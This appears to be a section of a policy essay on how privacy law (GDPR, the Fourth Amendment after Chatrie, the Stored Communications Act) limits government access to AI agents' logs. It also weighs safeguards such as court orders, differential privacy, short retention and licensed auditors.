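The AEPD warns that an agent's logs contain data about its users and the people its task concerns, and perhaps about people whose data it should never have processed. Any of them may have a right to see or correct their data. Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* notes that logging helps with audits but that excessive logs create risks. A company that saved everything an auditor might want could therefore break the law. If a statute listed the fields that companies must keep, auditors would get those fields and companies would have a legal reason to delete the rest.

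Courts also limit what a statute can require. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telephone and internet companies keep records of everyone's communications. In 2024 it allowed a French agency to match internet addresses to names in copyright cases, as long as providers stored the data in a way that kept officials from building detailed pictures of people's lives. If the court treated agents similarly, a law that let officials look up who is behind an agent's identifier would be much less likely to be struck down than one that made companies keep every user's full history.

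### American law and records held by companies

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Police generally need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime, and the judge who issues it must find probable cause and specify what they may search. But in the 1970s the Supreme Court held that people lose this protection for information they give to a company, first for bank records and then for dialled telephone numbers. Under this "third-party doctrine", police might not need a warrant to get an agent's entire history, because the user shares it with the deployer.

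*Chatrie* narrowed the doctrine. After a credit union in Virginia was robbed in 2019, police obtained a three-step warrant for Google's location data. Google first supplied one hour of anonymous data for phones within 150 metres of the credit union, then two hours of data for a shorter list of phones, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's. On 29 June 2026, the court held six to three that obtaining his location data was a search.

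Justice Elena Kagan's opinion, which four other justices joined, gave two main reasons for not applying the third-party doctrine. Location records reveal far more than cancelled cheques, and people do not really choose to share them, because companies collect them as a condition of ordinary phone use. Kagan compared Location History to emails and calendars, which "a user reasonably views as his own" even on Google's servers. The court also rejected the government's argument that two hours of data were too little to count. An earlier case had involved days or months of phone records, as NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains. The justices left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

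A personal agent's history looks more like a calendar than a cancelled cheque, but *Chatrie* does not settle whether police need a warrant to see it. Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, advise lawyers to combine *Chatrie* with a 2010 appeals court ruling that police need a warrant for the contents of emails held by a provider. A federal statute, the Stored Communications Act, also protects the "contents" of communications. Stanford CIS (2026), a research centre on internet law, describes an argument by Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell that prompts to an AI service count as contents. EFF, a digital rights group, maintains that the law already clearly requires a warrant. Lopez (2026), in *After Chatrie, the Real Fight Over Digital Privacy Is Just Beginning*, is less confident and warns that without legislation, *Chatrie* may be a high point for privacy.

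Two records of the same booking could have different legal statuses. The entry in a traveller's own agent history might be protected, while the travel site's record of the sale looks much more like the bank records of the 1970s. Police who needed a warrant for the agent history might ask the travel site for its record instead.

A consumer authority investigating a firm has more freedom than the police, since agencies can usually demand business records without a warrant. But the firm must have a chance to object. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles law that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand, because the law gave hotels no chance to have a neutral official review the demand first.

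Requests that start from a pattern are the most open to challenge. If the authority asked for everyone who cancelled more than 50 rooms, it would be searching many people's records to find a few suspects, as the police did in *Chatrie*. A federal appeals court held in 2024 that geofence warrants were unconstitutional general warrants. *Another Federal Judge Says Cell Tower Dumps Are Unconstitutional* (Cushing, 2026) reports that a second federal judge in Mississippi has rejected warrants for data on every phone that connected to certain towers. Requests for totals alone should be easier to defend, since officials receive nobody's individual records.

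### What courts have done with chatbot logs

*Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) reports that no federal court appeared to have decided by May whether people have a constitutional right to privacy in their chatbot histories. Investigators and litigants use these histories anyway. *ChatGPT como testigo* (Racovsky, 2026) cites a Washington Post count of at least 12 such cases in two years.

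In one child exploitation investigation, federal agents knew a suspect only by an online username. The suspect had told an undercover investigator about asking ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. In September 2025 the agents obtained a warrant requiring OpenAI to identify the user who had entered that prompt. They worked backwards from a record to a person, as the hotel authority does with its agent identifier. The search was unlikely to expose anyone else because the prompt was unusual, whereas a warrant for everyone who had asked about cheap hotels would expose thousands of people.

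Defendants have had little success keeping logs out of court. In June 2026 a judge in Manhattan refused to cancel a warrant for the ChatGPT records of Kim, who was accused of securities fraud and said the records would reveal his defence strategy. Suarez and Mieczkowski report that Kim may still object to the use of particular items. In a separate case, a judge ruled that a defendant's conversations with Claude lacked the protection given to conversations with a lawyer.

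The largest demands have come from private companies. In its copyright suit against OpenAI, the New York Times sought 20 million ChatGPT conversations, and in January 2026 a district judge upheld the order to produce them. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), the court relied on three safeguards: it had cut the number of logs from tens of billions, identifying details would be removed, and a protective order would restrict the logs' use. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* calls the demand an invasion of users' privacy and says that the company complied after its appeal failed. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs.

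Removing names is a weak safeguard for text that people write about themselves. In 2006 AOL released about 20 million searches with numbers in place of users' names, and reporters soon identified a woman in Georgia from hers. An agent's history, with its addresses, appointments and purchases, would often be easier to trace to a person.

Access to logs can also help victims. In February 2026 a gunman killed six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In June 2025 OpenAI had banned an account linked to the killer. Victims' families are suing the company for negligence. *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private* (Lee, 2026) reports that a US judge refused to keep the killer's conversations sealed. Without those logs, the families would find it much harder to show what OpenAI could have known.

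### Safeguards and what they cost an investigator

Chan and colleagues suggest that officials should get the least detailed information that will serve their purpose, from as few records as possible. Several safeguards apply this principle, and each makes some investigations slower or impossible.

A government can require a court order before a company reveals a name. In the hotel case, the totals pointed to 20 principals with an average of 65 cancelled rooms each. If a judge spent half an hour on each request, identifying them would take ten hours. Identifying all 3,800 principals who cancelled a room would take 1,900 hours, or about a year of one judge's work. The delay is tolerable in a serious case, and much of its value is that it makes mass requests impractical. But it could be out of proportion to a dispute over one €90 room, so the authority would probably drop such cases.

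With a zero-knowledge proof, the pricing firm could show that its log contains no client with more than ten reservations in a day, without naming any client. The authority would learn only the answer to the question it asked, so the agent would pass if it spread its 65 reservations over a week. The proof also wouldn't show whether the log itself was accurate.

Officials can study a market from totals with random noise added. Under a method called differential privacy, the typical size of the noise is

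b = s / ε

Here s is the most that one principal can change the total, and a smaller ε protects people better. With the usual kind of noise, the error stays within 3b about 95 per cent of the time.

Suppose ε is 0.5. One principal can change a count of principals by only 1, so b is 2 and the error is usually no more than 6. An official could no longer tell whether the hotel owner on a small street was a heavy canceller by asking for the number of heavy cancellers with and without that street. A count of 3,800 would hardly change, but a count of 20 might come back as 14 or 26. For the number of cancelled rooms, s might be 65, so the usual error could reach 390 in a total of 6,000. Noise therefore distorts the results for a small town much more than those of a national study. The keeper of the records must also limit how many questions officials ask, because they could average out the noise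 by repeating a question.

Short retention protects people even if a later government changes the rules, but it also destroys evidence. Chan and colleagues note that one Google service for business customers kept logs for only 72 hours, so if an authority heard of a suspicious booking on the fourth day, the logs would be gone. Users cannot count on deletion, since a court in the New York Times case ordered OpenAI to preserve even chats that users had deleted. A reasonable compromise is to delete conversations within weeks but keep a short entry for each significant action, with its time and principal, for longer. The authority could still count the 65 rooms, though it might never learn what the owner had asked for.

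Companies can go further and store histories only on users' devices. Google did this with Location History in July 2025, and says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. Investigators would then have to identify a suspect before they could get evidence from the histories, and could not use the histories to map agents.

Estonia lets people log in to a state portal and see which public bodies have looked up their data in participating databases. A similar record of searches for AI agents would discourage officials from looking up a neighbour or a former partner. The investigator has to give a reason for each search, but a suspect who sees that a search took place could destroy evidence. The authority should therefore be able to delay disclosing the search, with a judge's approval and a fixed end date. The record offers less protection against a government that has legalised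 mass searches, because every search would appear in it as legitimate.

For the hotel case, I would combine noisy totals, a judge's approval for the 20 names, and a delayed notice to each person. The histories of the other 3,780 principals could stay where they are.

### Whether governments could use what they collect

A government that collected every agent's history would not have the staff to read them. 2.5 million busy agents might make 250 million requests a day, which software would have to screen. In its test, the monitoring program Aegis wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of harmless calls, a rate that would produce about 3 million false alarms a day. If an official needed five minutes to dismiss each one, the government would need about 36,000 officials for this alone. An authority that starts from complaints has far less to read, so the authority's small budget is another reason to prefer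 targeted requests.

Money would not solve the whole problem. Hadfield argues that governments lack knowledge as well as technical staff, because most knowledge of how advanced models behave is inside the companies that build them. This gap matters more for judging whether an agent is safe than for counting the reservations it makes, which an ordinary auditor could learn to do.

Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose "regulatory markets" to make use of private expertise. The government decides what result it wants and licenses private firms to achieve it. Each AI company must choose one of these firms, which turns the result into detailed requirements and checks that the company meets them. The government checks the licensed firms' results. Hadfield's examples include biological weapons and bias in hiring, but the scheme could also cover agents' records. A government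 might require companies to be able to name, within a day, the principal behind 99 per cent of a random sample of bookings. The licensed firms would inspect the records, and officials would see only the results unless they opened a case.

Companies that choose their own auditors may pick lenient ones. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave top marks to many bad mortgage securities, and the banks that sold the securities paid for the ratings. There is good evidence that paying auditors differently helps. In an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned pollution auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants polluted less. A government could do the same with auditors of AI agents, but companies would lose the free choice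 of auditor that Hadfield's market depends on.

Licensed auditors would also hold sensitive records, so they would need the same limits on retention and reuse as officials. A government could not use auditors to avoid the Fourth Amendment, because American courts can treat a private firm that searches on the government's behalf as part of the government. Auditors could check whether firms like the pricing company keep honest records, but officials with legal powers would still have to find hidden operators.
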